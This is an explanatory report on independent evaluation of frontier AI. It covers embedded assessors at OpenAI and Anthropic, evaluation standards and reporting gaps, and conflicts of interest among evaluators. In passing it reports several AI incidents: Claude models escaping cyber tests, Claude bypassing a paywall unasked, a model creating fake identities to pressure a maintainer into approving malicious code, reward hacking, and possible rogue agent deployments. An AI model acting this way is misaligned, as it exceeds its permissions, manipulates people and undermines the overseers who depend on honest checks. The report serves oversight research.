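- METR searches OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date for bad behaviour that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. It sets its own priorities within that run.
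- Transluce checks how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task properly.
- Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability (the study of a model's internal calculations), helps OpenAI monitor and debug training.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers Goodfire's part closer to contract work because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. That seems right, although Goodfire will also publish some findings. The table therefore compares the other three with METR's assessment at Anthropic. A dash means the term is unknown, not that there is none.

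| | METR at Anthropic, August to October | Apollo Research at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 11 weeks | 4 months | — | 6 weeks from early December |
| Access | Private risk report; data on training, computing power, staff numbers and AI use | Selected models, saved copies, training data, test results and monitoring records | Saved copies, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | A handful of models with their full reasoning; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
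| Payment | None, but free use of models | — | None, under METR's general policy | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Staff contact | About 15 interviews | Approved staff; OpenAI must be told before substantive talks with others | — | — |
| Redaction | Anthropic may remove any non-public information | OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI removes confidential information | OpenAI may ask to remove non-public information |
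| Publication | One assessment and one review, both on 5 November | Two reports | Findings, after redaction | One report, with no results on models used only inside OpenAI |

Apollo Research's work could reach the lower end of AAL-2, because it lasts four months and follows models from training into internal use. But it covers only subversion, and OpenAI selects much of the material. METR's work at OpenAI is deep but covers a single training run, so it is closer to AAL-1. Transluce's work also fits AAL-1, because it lasts six weeks and involves selected tests, although its staff will see at least one internal model. Nothing in the pilot approaches AAL-3, since each assessor would struggle to discover whether OpenAI had withheld something important.

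### The dispute over the terms

Nobody seriously disputes that the pilot offers less than Altman promised, but people disagree about how much this matters. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says that its access "is not comparable to" an employee's.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read Slack, the messaging tool OpenAI's staff use to discuss their work. Von Arx values interviews because staff "tell you what you're missing".

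Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI dismissed in October, had been the company's technical contact for two outside evaluators. He argued that embedded auditing will achieve its aims only if auditors have the same access as employees and aren't simply hired for a specific job. After their dismissal, the three said they feared OpenAI was retreating from its promise.

OpenAI replied that there is no standard yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for assessing its safety claims.

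The lack of a standard is a fair reason to start with a pilot, but it doesn't explain why the pilot offers so much less than Altman promised. He made that promise without waiting for a standard, and Anthropic had let METR in on broader terms a month earlier. The narrow scope is probably the least serious complaint. A small team has to choose a question, as METR did at Anthropic, and a broad assignment lasting six weeks would probably be shallow. Restrictions on whom assessors can talk to are worse, because they make it harder to discover that the question was the wrong one. Employees may also hesitate to raise a concern if the assessor must tell OpenAI before discussing it properly with them.

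The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is also serious. At Anthropic, the unreleased models made a sustained acceleration visible. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests worked well on released models and badly on a stronger internal one, it could publish only the reassuring finding about the released models. The full report would go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could act on the unpublished finding. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to that committee.

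The assessors respond to such limits by disclosing them. Apollo Research calls its right to do so "meta-transparency" and considers it an essential part of the agreement. Transluce will report what access it requested, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo Research that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo Research can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the assessors establish it independently, perhaps from the monitor's records. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo Research can state in its report that the company declined and explain how this limits the conclusions. Readers would then know that information was missing, but not that the monitor had been off for a week.

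Such disclosure is still useful because it prevents a developer from presenting a restricted assessment as a full one and would make repeated refusals embarrassing. It is less useful when outsiders cannot tell whether a gap is trivial or alarming. Evaluators could help by stating how much their confidence depends on the missing evidence, for instance with one estimate based on everything they saw and another based only on what they can publish.

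### Investigating incidents

Inside access is also useful after an incident. Investigators start with a known event and try to establish what the model did, why nobody stopped it, and whether it has happened elsewhere. Two outside evaluators investigated the attack on Hugging Face, with Korbak as their technical contact. Anthropic arranged for METR to review the cases in which Claude models had escaped from cyber tests.

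The hardest part is finding incidents that the company has missed. Anthropic at first missed its fourth case, which came to light because METR was due to carry out a review.

Random checks would probably miss a single bad run among 141,000. An investigator would do better to search all the records with a different method from the company's. This requires access to every run, not just those the company considers relevant.

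Some incidents happen in a company's everyday work, where an outside tester would have no reason to look. Bot Mutiny describes one in which Claude, without being asked, bypassed a paywall to collect vote counts from Georgia during an internal statistics project at Anthropic. Anthropic says the model did not reach any individual voter's records. An embedded assessor could check this claim against the records of what Claude accessed.

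Evaluators can also end up investigating themselves. In a test run by AISI, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to press a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. AISI says its investigations have found no evidence of real-world harm, but it had set up the test itself. As with an incident at a developer, it would be better for another organisation to check any harm and the precautions. METR also expects to test OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents, as it has done before with the research group Redwood Research.

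## Guidance on running and reporting tests, and how far practice follows it

As OpenAI said, embedded assessment has no standard yet, and most other ways of testing a model are only slightly more standardized. The most detailed international guidance covers automated benchmarks, in which a program or a second model scores the replies. Nearly all of it dates from 2026, and much of it is still in draft.

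### What the official documents cover

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science includes government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, and compares methods of testing AI. *Best Practice* is its first guidance document. The network completed it around the time of its July meeting in Seoul, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

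The network wrote the guidance mainly for outside evaluators, including new ones, who run existing tests. It doesn't cover building tests, interpreting results, red-teaming, behavioural tendencies or human uplift. It also refers readers elsewhere for most issues specific to testing agents, which members plan to take up next. The pharmacy chain would find advice on running a set of dosing questions, but not on posing as a nurse or watching customers use the chatbot. The network also hasn't settled whether a cheaper version of a test counts as good practice, or which steps a small evaluator should drop first when money is short.

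The network often refers readers to AI 800-2, a draft by NIST's CAISI, for more detail. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft from January to 31 March 2026, and in July the network was still citing the January version. Unlike the network's document, AI 800-2 has a full section on analysing and reporting results.

NIST is also preparing a formal standard on testing, and its *Outline* (2025) tries to settle the vocabulary first. Evaluation is the general term, and testing is one way to do it, following a strictly specified procedure that others can repeat. Verification means checking that a product meets its specification, which is narrower than how Brundage and colleagues use the word. Validation means checking that the product suits its intended use. If the chain's specification calls for answers that match an approved drug database,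 the chatbot could pass verification but fail validation because customers misread the answers.

NIST plans to hand its draft of the testing standard to the US committee that contributes to ISO and IEC, two international standards organisations. After that, NIST would have no more influence than any other contributor. On 30 July 2026, NIST still listed the standard as an outline, while a companion draft on public documentation of models and datasets was out for comment.

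ISO and IEC have a series on testing AI, numbered 42119. The overview applies existing software-testing standards to AI and costs 159 Swiss francs (ISO/IEC, 2025). A part on verification and validation reached a late draft in 2026 (ISO/IEC, 2026). The part on red-teaming, which ISO/IEC registered as a project in April 2025, is less advanced. They intend it to cover planning, attack methods and reporting.

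The part most relevant to chatbots covers systems that take text and return text. EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) presents it as the first international standard for testing generative AI. ISO/IEC lists it as a working group's draft that will build on the red-teaming part, so a delay to the red-teaming part could delay this one too.

| Document | Status | What it leaves open |
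|---|---|---|
| Network's best practice | Complete, July 2026 | Building tests, interpreting results, red-teaming, most of agent testing |
| NIST AI 800-2 | First public draft, January 2026 | Tests other than automated benchmarks |
| NIST testing standard | Outline, as of July 2026 | Specific methods |
| ISO/IEC 42119-2, overview | Published, November 2025 | Red-teaming and text generation, which have their own parts |
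| ISO/IEC 42119-3, verification and validation | Draft, 2026 | Final text |
| ISO/IEC 42119-7, red-teaming | Registered project | Full text |
| ISO/IEC 42119-8, text generation | Working group's draft | Final text |

These documents are not binding by themselves, but a law or contract can require what they cover. For example, the network notes that the EU's code of practice requires model evaluations to be reproducible and to show that their results hold outside the test.

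### One test from start to finish

The network's guidance and its members' companion posts together give a fairly clear routine for a single benchmark. Suppose the pharmacy chain has 1,000 dosing questions and wants to use them properly.

1. Purpose: the chain writes down the decision that the test will inform, which is whether to launch, and the score that would change its mind. France's institute, INESIA, recommends starting this way when resources are limited.
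2. Use or threat: the questions represent adults asking about common medicines for themselves or their children. They don't represent someone seeking a lethal dose, and the chain states this.
3. Version: the chain records the exact model, its instructions, whether the filters were on, and which company's servers ran it. Two companies can serve the same model with materially different abilities, so the chain first checks a few results against published scores.
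4. Elicitation: it records the wording of the prompt, the reasoning effort and the temperature (a setting that controls how random the replies are). It keeps a record of the settings it tried and rejected.
5. Scoring: a second model marks the replies, and pharmacists mark a representative sample of the same replies. The chain reports how often the two agree.
6. Uncertainty: the chatbot answers each question several times, and the chain reports a margin of error. Because bad doses can injure people, it reports the worst results as well as the average.
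7. Failures: staff read wrong and strange answers, looking for misunderstood questions, needless refusals, shortcuts and signs that the model recognised the test. The chain keeps complete logs from both the chatbot and the judge.
8. Disclosure: the chain publishes the purpose, method, version, limits and any conflict of interest, but keeps some questions private.

On the fourth step, the network says that adjusting the prompt on the same questions that produce the final score is "one of the most common and consequential mistakes". If the chain tried ten equally good prompts on 200 questions and reported the best result, chance alone could add as much as 4 points on average to a score of about 80%. The gain would be smaller if the prompts tended to succeed on the same questions.

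To prevent this, the network suggests using two to five questions for early experiments, 70–80% of the set for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% for the reported score. With 1,000 questions, about 250 would be left for the final test, and a score of 80% would have a margin of 5 points either way. With 200 questions, about 50 would be left, and the margin would grow to 11 points. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of questions matters more. A chain with 200 questions would probably do better to tune on 50 and save 150 for the final test, cutting the margin to about 6 points.

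When two models are compared, the network wants the marking to be identical in every case, but the prompts can differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do at its best. A prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about that model's ability. If the chain used different prompts, it would have to tune both with similar effort, or the comparison would partly measure how hard its staff had worked on each.

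The seventh step, reading the runs, takes the most work and may change the result most. It roughly halved METR's estimate for GPT-5.4. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) recommends that every model and benchmark release be expected to include this step, because the public currently has to take the scores on trust. The paper also proposes a public record of each benchmark's known problems, so that later testers don't have to rediscover them. Evaluators now tend to publish the flaws they find in scattered blog posts and social media threads.

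### What published results leave out

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) measured how much of this information reaches the public. They used 52 papers on evaluation to work out what a good report should contain, and interviewed evaluators, engineers and policy staff. Their software then gathered results from leaderboards, developers and outside testers and recorded which details were missing. It covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results from 30 organisations.

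The software first had to establish what each score referred to. Sources may use different names for the same model, such as "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4", and a 99.4% score for GPT-5 "on MATH" actually comes from MATH-500, one of several tests in the MATH family. The team therefore treated each combination of model, benchmark and scoring method as a separate item.

Of 50,461 such combinations, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. For an ordinary benchmark, the team looked for only two settings, the temperature and the maximum length of a reply, and each was missing more than 90% of the time. For tests of agents, they also looked for a description of the evaluation plan and its limits, and never found either. When developers and outsiders had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average and the developers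 supplied none.

These figures depend on what the software could find. A developer may have reported the temperature in an appendix that wasn't included in the database, so 96.5% is better read as the share of results that readers can't easily repeat than as the share whose testers disclosed too little.

The team's figure for the documentation of benchmarks is less reliable. The median benchmark had about three of the 28 details on their list (10.7%). Most of these details were supposed to come from automatically generated summaries of each benchmark, but only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching summary. The median benchmark was therefore credited with none of the details that depended on one, however thorough its original paper was. Another detail, whether a benchmark is still in use, had no automatic source.

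The finding on repeated testing depends less on missing fields. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs. The team also found 181 cases in which several organisations had reported the same measure for the same model, and in 52% of them the scores differed by more than the team's 5% threshold. Some of those gaps will be due to chance, because the team used the same threshold for small and large benchmarks. Different prompts or settings may explain others, but no one can check this unless the organisations publish their settings.

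Outside reporting also varies by type of benchmark. Developers were the only source for 15.1% of results on agent benchmarks, compared with 0.8% on safety benchmarks. Companies buying agents for office work therefore rely more on the seller's own figures than safety researchers do. The collection leans towards English-language tests and the most advanced models, so results could be quite different for smaller models and other languages.

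Reuel and colleagues show gaps in the documentation of tests without grading anyone. A specialist sees which settings are missing, while an official sees a plain sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." Leaving out grades seems wise for now, since grading would count every gap in the database against a developer.

### What developers commit to in advance

A test result is more useful if the developer has said beforehand how it would respond. After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve companies published safety frameworks, which describe how they will identify, measure and limit catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, rated all twelve for the organisation SaferAI. They scored each company from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear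 power and aviation. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "may consider".

Anthropic scored highest overall with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A company that adopted the best commitment among the twelve companies on each criterion would score 54%.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with the best existing commitments |
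|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting thresholds | 17% | 39% |
| Limiting risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Companies are weakest overall on thresholds, which determine what a test result leads to. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. As a result, outsiders often can't tell whether a reported pass or fail should have stopped a model's release. No company scored above 10% on open-ended red-teaming to find risks that aren't already on its list.

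The ratings cover only what companies promise, so a company that promises a lot gets a high score even if it does little, and one that tests carefully gets a low score if it writes little. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card (a public document about a model and its tests) although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. A company can also earn points for having a threshold, even one set too high to matter.

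The scores are low partly because of the criteria used. These come from a 2025 proposal whose lead author is also one of the raters, and companies in a young field were likely to fall short of aviation's standards. The raters disclose that SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, the Emirati company that came third. Other groups rank the companies differently. AI Lab Watch, which considers more than the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead. The exact ranking therefore deserves little weight. The finding that the commitments are vague is better supported, because the raters published quotations and reasons for all 780 scores, which readers can check.

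Companies also revise their frameworks. The rating of Anthropic applies to its May 2025 framework, which the company replaced in February 2026. Some revisions had weakened earlier commitments without explanation, and the raters suggest that companies publish a list of changes with reasons. Without one, outsiders have to compare versions line by line to find out whether a company has lowered its standard or is applying something it learned.

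### How much to disclose

In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), the Canadian AI Safety Institute argues that evaluators should share as much as possible, with three exceptions: test data that contains dangerous knowledge, attack methods that would help malicious people, and test questions that could end up in training data.

The institute would adjust the amount of detail for each audience. If a tester finds a jailbreak that reliably produces instructions for a weapon, the developer needs the full prompt to fix the fault, and a government institute may need it to check other models. A description of the test and its result is enough for the public. Evaluators who use a set of dangerous questions can publish how experts wrote and checked them, perhaps with some harmless invented examples.

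When test questions are kept secret, outsiders can't check them for mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues, for instance, had to read the supposedly harmful requests to find that some were acceptable. Someone other than the creator of a private test therefore needs to inspect its questions in confidence, but few evaluators report arranging this.

There is still disagreement about how many questions to withhold. A small private portion is a weak check for contamination. Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions, 50 of them private, and a model scores about 80%. The gap between its public and private scores would have a margin of error of about 12 points either way, so a 5-point boost from memorisation would easily go unnoticed. If half the questions were private, the margin would be 7 points. The Canadian institute also favours withholding a large proportion, but its reason is that developers can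 use the public questions to generate similar ones and train on those.

A neutral body can also hold all the questions and run the test itself. NIST started a programme of this kind in the summer of 2026. Bordoloi (2026), in *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*, reports that it begins with image analysis, so it doesn't yet help anyone choose a chatbot. Participation is voluntary, and PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* adds that NIST warned against reading too much into early results from so few tasks. If a model ran on its developer's servers, the developer would still receive every question during the test, so evaluators would need a contractual ban on training on the questions, like the one SecureBio imposes.

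However, these risks explain very little of what is missing from published results. Disclosing a dosing test's temperature setting, maximum reply length, model version, number of attempts and funder would not help a poisoner or reveal the questions. Evaluators could disclose these details for almost every test while keeping the questions private. Developers may consider some details of their testing software a trade secret, but they should state that their reason for withholding them is commercial.

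### Whether to set standards now

NIST kept specific methods out of its outline because the field is changing too quickly to standardise them. Recent experience supports that view. The hard tasks that METR added in January 2026 were hard enough for only a few months, while the ISO/IEC project on red-teaming, registered in April 2025, has not yet published a standard. A benchmark or passing score chosen at the start of such a process could be obsolete by the time the standard was published. The Canadian institute adds that rigid reporting rules can encourage companies to game them.

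The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, told NIST that standards should be voluntary and led by industry so that they can adapt as the technology advances. Its members have an interest in avoiding binding rules. In *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, Abdu and Jacobs warn that relying on evaluations to govern AI shifts power over policy to the companies that make it, because those companies also play a large part in designing and promoting the evaluations. On that view, waiting for the science to mature is also risky, because companies' own habits may become the standard in the meantime.

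Setting rules for reporting before rules for testing would resolve much of the disagreement. Whatever researchers learn about measuring deception or dangerous knowledge, readers will still need to know which model was tested, with what settings and how many attempts. CAISI already has a template for evaluation reports, and a standard based on something like it would be unlikely to become outdated quickly. The choice of questions and thresholds needs to be more flexible. The Chinese standard is a partial example, with a fixed procedure under which testers are to update their question banks at least monthly.

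Reporting rules wouldn't fully address Abdu and Jacobs's criticism, because a company could follow every rule and still choose only tests it expected to pass. Readers would then get accurate details about a selection of tests that favored the company. To correct this, someone else would need the freedom to choose a different test, and the access and money to run it.

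## What makes an evaluator independent

Independence has several parts, and an evaluator can have some of them without the others. An outside evaluator who wants to run a different test may still need the developer's permission and money to do so, and its goodwill to be invited back. Kalkar and colleagues point out that the leading developers largely decide what gets tested, who tests it, who pays and what the public sees.

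| Part of independence | How a lack of it could bias a finding |
|---|---|
| Ownership | An evaluator with shares in the developer loses money if a bad report lowers their price. |
| Payment | An evaluator that lives on one client's fees can't afford to lose that client. |
| Choice of evaluator | The developer can pick whoever is most likely to approve. |
| Control of scope | The developer can leave out the questions it expects to do badly on. |
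| Editorial control | The developer can cut the worst findings, or the evidence for them. |
| Future access | The evaluator may soften a report in order to test the next model. |
| Staff movement | Someone who hopes to work for the developer may go easy on it, and someone who used to may defend former colleagues. |
| Shared outlook | The evaluator and the developer may overlook the same problem because they think alike. |

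Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally, but Anthropic still chooses its evaluators.

Letting a developer choose its evaluator can bias the published result even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose each of five evaluators independently has a 30% chance of judging a borderline model safe enough. With a randomly assigned evaluator, the developer has a 30% chance of a favourable report. If the developer can predict the verdicts and choose accordingly, its chance rises to about 83% (1 − 0.7⁵), because it needs only one of the five to be favourable.

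### An incentive is not yet a bias

A conflict of interest is a reason to check a finding but doesn't prove it wrong. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites research showing that conflicts of interest in financial auditing systematically push auditors' findings in management's favour. It also gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts and ignored signs of fraud.

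The most direct evidence that AI evaluators' relationships with companies affect their work comes from an evaluator's own account. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wrote that its need for good working relationships had affected the project's design and some smaller decisions. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, avoided inviting obvious comparisons between companies, and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, including the unflattering one that the companies' agents plausibly could have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without anyone's knowledge or permission.

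The relationships influenced what METR published, but there is no sign that they reversed a finding. METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report was critical even though METR depended on Anthropic for access, which is some evidence against a strong bias.

However, published reports are a selected sample. Each company in METR's spring project could withdraw silently at any point before approving the use of its non-public information. If companies with worse results were more likely to leave, the rest would look better than the industry as a whole. A veto has a similar effect. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have stopped its publication or redacted any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed only minor wording and details, not its conclusions. That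 is reassuring about this review, but if Anthropic had vetoed it, the public might never have known it existed.

Two evaluators, only one of whom has the suspected conflict of interest, could assess the same material without seeing each other's conclusions. If their conclusions repeatedly differed in the same direction, that would be stronger evidence of bias than the incentive alone.

### What AEF-1 requires

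AEF-1 is the main attempt to write down what independence requires in practice. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published it as a set of minimum operating conditions for third-party evaluations. The evaluators largely wrote their own rules: METR (2025) reported that its staff had contributed, and SecureBio helped develop the standard. SecureBio also explains how it applies each part:

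- Access and resources: it requests a version close to the one the public will use, and another without filters or safety training. If its access was too limited to judge something relevant, its public report says so.
- Conflicts of interest: AEF-1 rules out organisational or financial control by the company under test and requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts. SecureBio also refuses payment that depends on the result.
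- Analytic autonomy: SecureBio controls the analysis, the interpretation and the text of its public report, as well as the methods.
- Transparency: it publishes which tests it ran, with what software and settings, what scores it got, and how long it had the model.
- Publication and sensitive information: SecureBio's rules on redaction, which don't let a developer remove a result for being unfavourable, come under this heading.

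SecureBio publishes separate reports to keep developers from taking its findings out of context, and it issues corrections if it finds errors or changes its mind. It may also refuse to run a test if the protections against misuse are too weak.

AEF-1 relies largely on disclosure. If a developer allows only a few days for testing, an evaluator can still comply by reporting the short window and its likely effect on the conclusions. Readers then know that the testing was limited, but only the developer can give the evaluator time to do more.

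### The Forum's letter to developers

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) turns to the developers' side. More than 100 people signed this open letter of 18 September, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan and the heads of several evaluation groups. It calls on all the leading AI companies to embed evaluators and sets five conditions:

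1. Independence: developers should not own or govern the evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make any reward depend on its findings. The evaluator should have full editorial control.
2. Variety: each company should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree, with each other or with the company's staff.
3. Transparency: evaluators should be able to publish their findings and evidence and to speak directly to the company's board. The company may redact only for a limited time, and only to protect such things as intellectual property, privacy and security.
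4. Protection from retaliation: evaluators need protection against lawsuits, and funding that will continue even if their conclusions are unflattering.
5. Access: evaluators should have the same access as the senior staff who do comparable work, including private conversations with relevant employees.

The first condition allows a developer to pay for an evaluation, but it would exclude a consultancy that also earned substantial fees from the same developer for other work, as Arthur Andersen did at Enron. The fifth condition goes well beyond OpenAI's pilot, in which most assessors see only selected material.

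The limit on redactions might change less than it appears to, because a company could probably describe cuts like those Anthropic made to METR's assessment as protecting intellectual property. The limit would do little unless someone outside the company judged such claims.

These conditions bind a company only if it agrees to them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends a contract that covers access, the handling of information, conflicts of interest and legal protection for the evaluator. It also warns that evaluators could be less independent if the developer has too much control over their notes and records. An evaluator whose notes stay on the developer's servers may be unable to defend a disputed finding after the contract ends.

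### Bak-Coleman's critique

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman argues that the Forum's members are much less independent than they appear. The paper traces money and careers and describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move freely among all three. Many of the charities belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much research on AI risk.

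After that post appeared, people involved in the Forum's work pointed Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. Bak-Coleman responded with a second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), which claims that AEF-1 has large gaps. It opens with an invented evaluator, Andy, who has left an AI company and given his shares to his sister. A charity run by his father, an investor in the company, funds his work. During the evaluation, the company offers him a better-paid job, and he worries that he would lose the offer and any later invitations if his report were harsh. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question in AEF-1's checklist would reveal any of this.

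Section 2.4 of AEF-1 includes a general requirement that the evaluator has "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". A job offer from the company under test is plainly such a conflict. An evaluator who kept quiet about an offer would therefore break the standard, but could answer the checklist questions truthfully without mentioning it.

#### Recent jobs and job offers

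On employment, the checklist covers only staff who "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". Bak-Coleman is right that this leaves out someone who resigned last month or hopes to start next month. Scientific journals commonly count past interests too. *PNAS*, for example, counts those from the previous 48 months.

Bak-Coleman describes two real cases. One member of METR's team for the Anthropic assessment was discussing a job with Anthropic, and METR answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. The answer was correct, and METR disclosed the talks elsewhere in the report. In the other case, someone who had recently left OpenAI worked on METR's spring report, which covered OpenAI, and the former job was not listed on the report's AEF-1 checklist. The checklist can therefore miss things readers would want to know, though neither case shows that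 anyone changed a finding. Adding questions about job talks and about jobs held in the past few years would be an easy fix.

#### Competitors' control

Section 2.2 bars the company under test from controlling the evaluator, but doesn't bar its rivals from doing so. An evaluator controlled by a rival would have a reason to be too harsh. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Goodfire, one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, in which Anthropic invested in 2025. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that an investment isn't control, and AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose equity that a competitor holds in them. The two main heart associations in the United States go further. On their guideline panels, a member with ties to a competing product's maker may join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations concerned. The Forum could adopt a similar rule by letting an evaluator with ties to a rival collect evidence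 but not write the conclusions.

#### Family ties

AEF-1 covers direct equity held by a spouse, partner or dependant, but Bak-Coleman's example of the sister shows how narrow that is. Relatives' jobs can matter as much as their shares. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano had joined after the investigation ended. If AEF-1 explicitly asked evaluators to disclose relatives' positions and their dates, readers could check the timing in the report.

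#### Donors' stakes

The control and ownership sections that Bak-Coleman quotes cover the company under test and its competitors. A donor who owns shares in an AI company could fund its evaluator without falling under either section, so the evaluator would again have to recognise the conflict and report it under the general requirement. Bak-Coleman expects defenders to reply that some donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold their shares. That would weaken the financial motive, but the critique is partly about whether the public can trust the arrangement. METR's own policy similarly tests whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail of a conflict would trust the assessment materially less.

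It is also unclear how donors' interests would bias an evaluator. A donor with shares in AI companies would presumably prefer reassuring reports, while one who funds evaluators out of fear of AI might prefer alarming ones, and the same donor can have both motives.

#### Dependence on future access

Bak-Coleman's charge about future access is the hardest to answer, because METR's spring report shows such concerns affecting an evaluator's choices. No rule for evaluators can oblige a company to invite them back. The Forum's letter calls for protection from retaliation and for secure funding, but funding doesn't help an evaluator that has no model to test. For joint testing programmes, Adan and colleagues propose access that lasts several years, with the terms and renewal date in writing. The same arrangement would help independent evaluators, because one with three years of access left could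 publish a harsh report without immediately risking the next one.

### A small field with shared views

Even an evaluator with secure access and no financial stake may think much as the developer does. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI companies' employees. METR also works in a research centre that hosts staff from those companies. Gyges compares this with the rules for accountants, who would generally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing.

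AI companies and safety officials usually reply, Curi reports, that the field has always been small and that people who have worked at the leading companies are well suited to testing their models. This argument has considerable merit. Someone who has never trained a large model may not know which records to request or when an odd result comes from a fault in the test. Barring everyone with a friend or former employer in the industry would exclude many of the people able to do the work.

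But the ties still have effects, even though scarcity explains them. Scarcity is also less severe for some kinds of testing. Curi mentions that many companies already evaluate AI systems for clients, including the defence contractor Booz Allen, whose head of AI complains that common evaluations rarely measure how often models create software vulnerabilities. The skills needed to study whether a model might escape human control are probably much rarer.

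A shared outlook probably affects which questions evaluators ask more than the answers they reach. A team that mostly worries about catastrophe will look for catastrophic risks and may never ask whether a health chatbot confuses parents. In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a poorly built system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect companies more than the public. The centre is a member of the Forum, so the concern exists within the Forum as well as among its critics.

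Several measures would help keep evaluations independent without excluding the experts. A person with close ties to the developer could advise on methods while someone else writes the conclusions. Embedding groups with different priorities, as the Forum's letter proposes, would widen the range of questions. Kalkar and colleagues want lawmakers, not evaluators, to decide which risks warrant regulation, so that evaluators' own views have less influence on policy.

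Evaluators can also publish more of their evidence. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control, so standards can't develop if readers must rely on opaque judgments. When the evidence is public, sceptics can dispute the evaluators' interpretation of it, so the evaluators' shared outlook matters less.

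### Who chooses, who pays and who can stop

Most proposals for reform try to break the financial link between developers and the evaluators they hire. Koivula and Tlaie propose a fund into which the leading companies would each pay perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10–50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, would bring the founding members together and provide the initial funding. Assessors would also have a protected channel for reporting interference.

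METR's assessment at Anthropic took two and a half people eleven weeks, or about half a person-year. At a generous $1 million per person-year, $10 million would pay for about 19 assessments of that size, not counting computing costs. A shortage of skilled people or good access would probably limit the number of assessments before a shortage of money did.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors and assign them to companies. Companies that opted in would pay a fee to finance the system. The memo argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent, so the government should oversee private auditors instead of doing all the testing itself. But the clearinghouse would be federal too, so a politically minded administration could try to influence which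 auditors get accredited.

Suppose an evaluator reports three weeks before a launch that a new model's biology safeguards often fail. The developer is angry and would like a gentler evaluator next time. What it can do depends on the arrangement:

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Who can end the work | Weakness that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contract | The developer | The developer | The developer | The evaluator needs the next contract |
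| Pooled industry fund | The fund | Several developers, through the fund | The fund, or a developer that refuses access | Companies can threaten to stop contributing |
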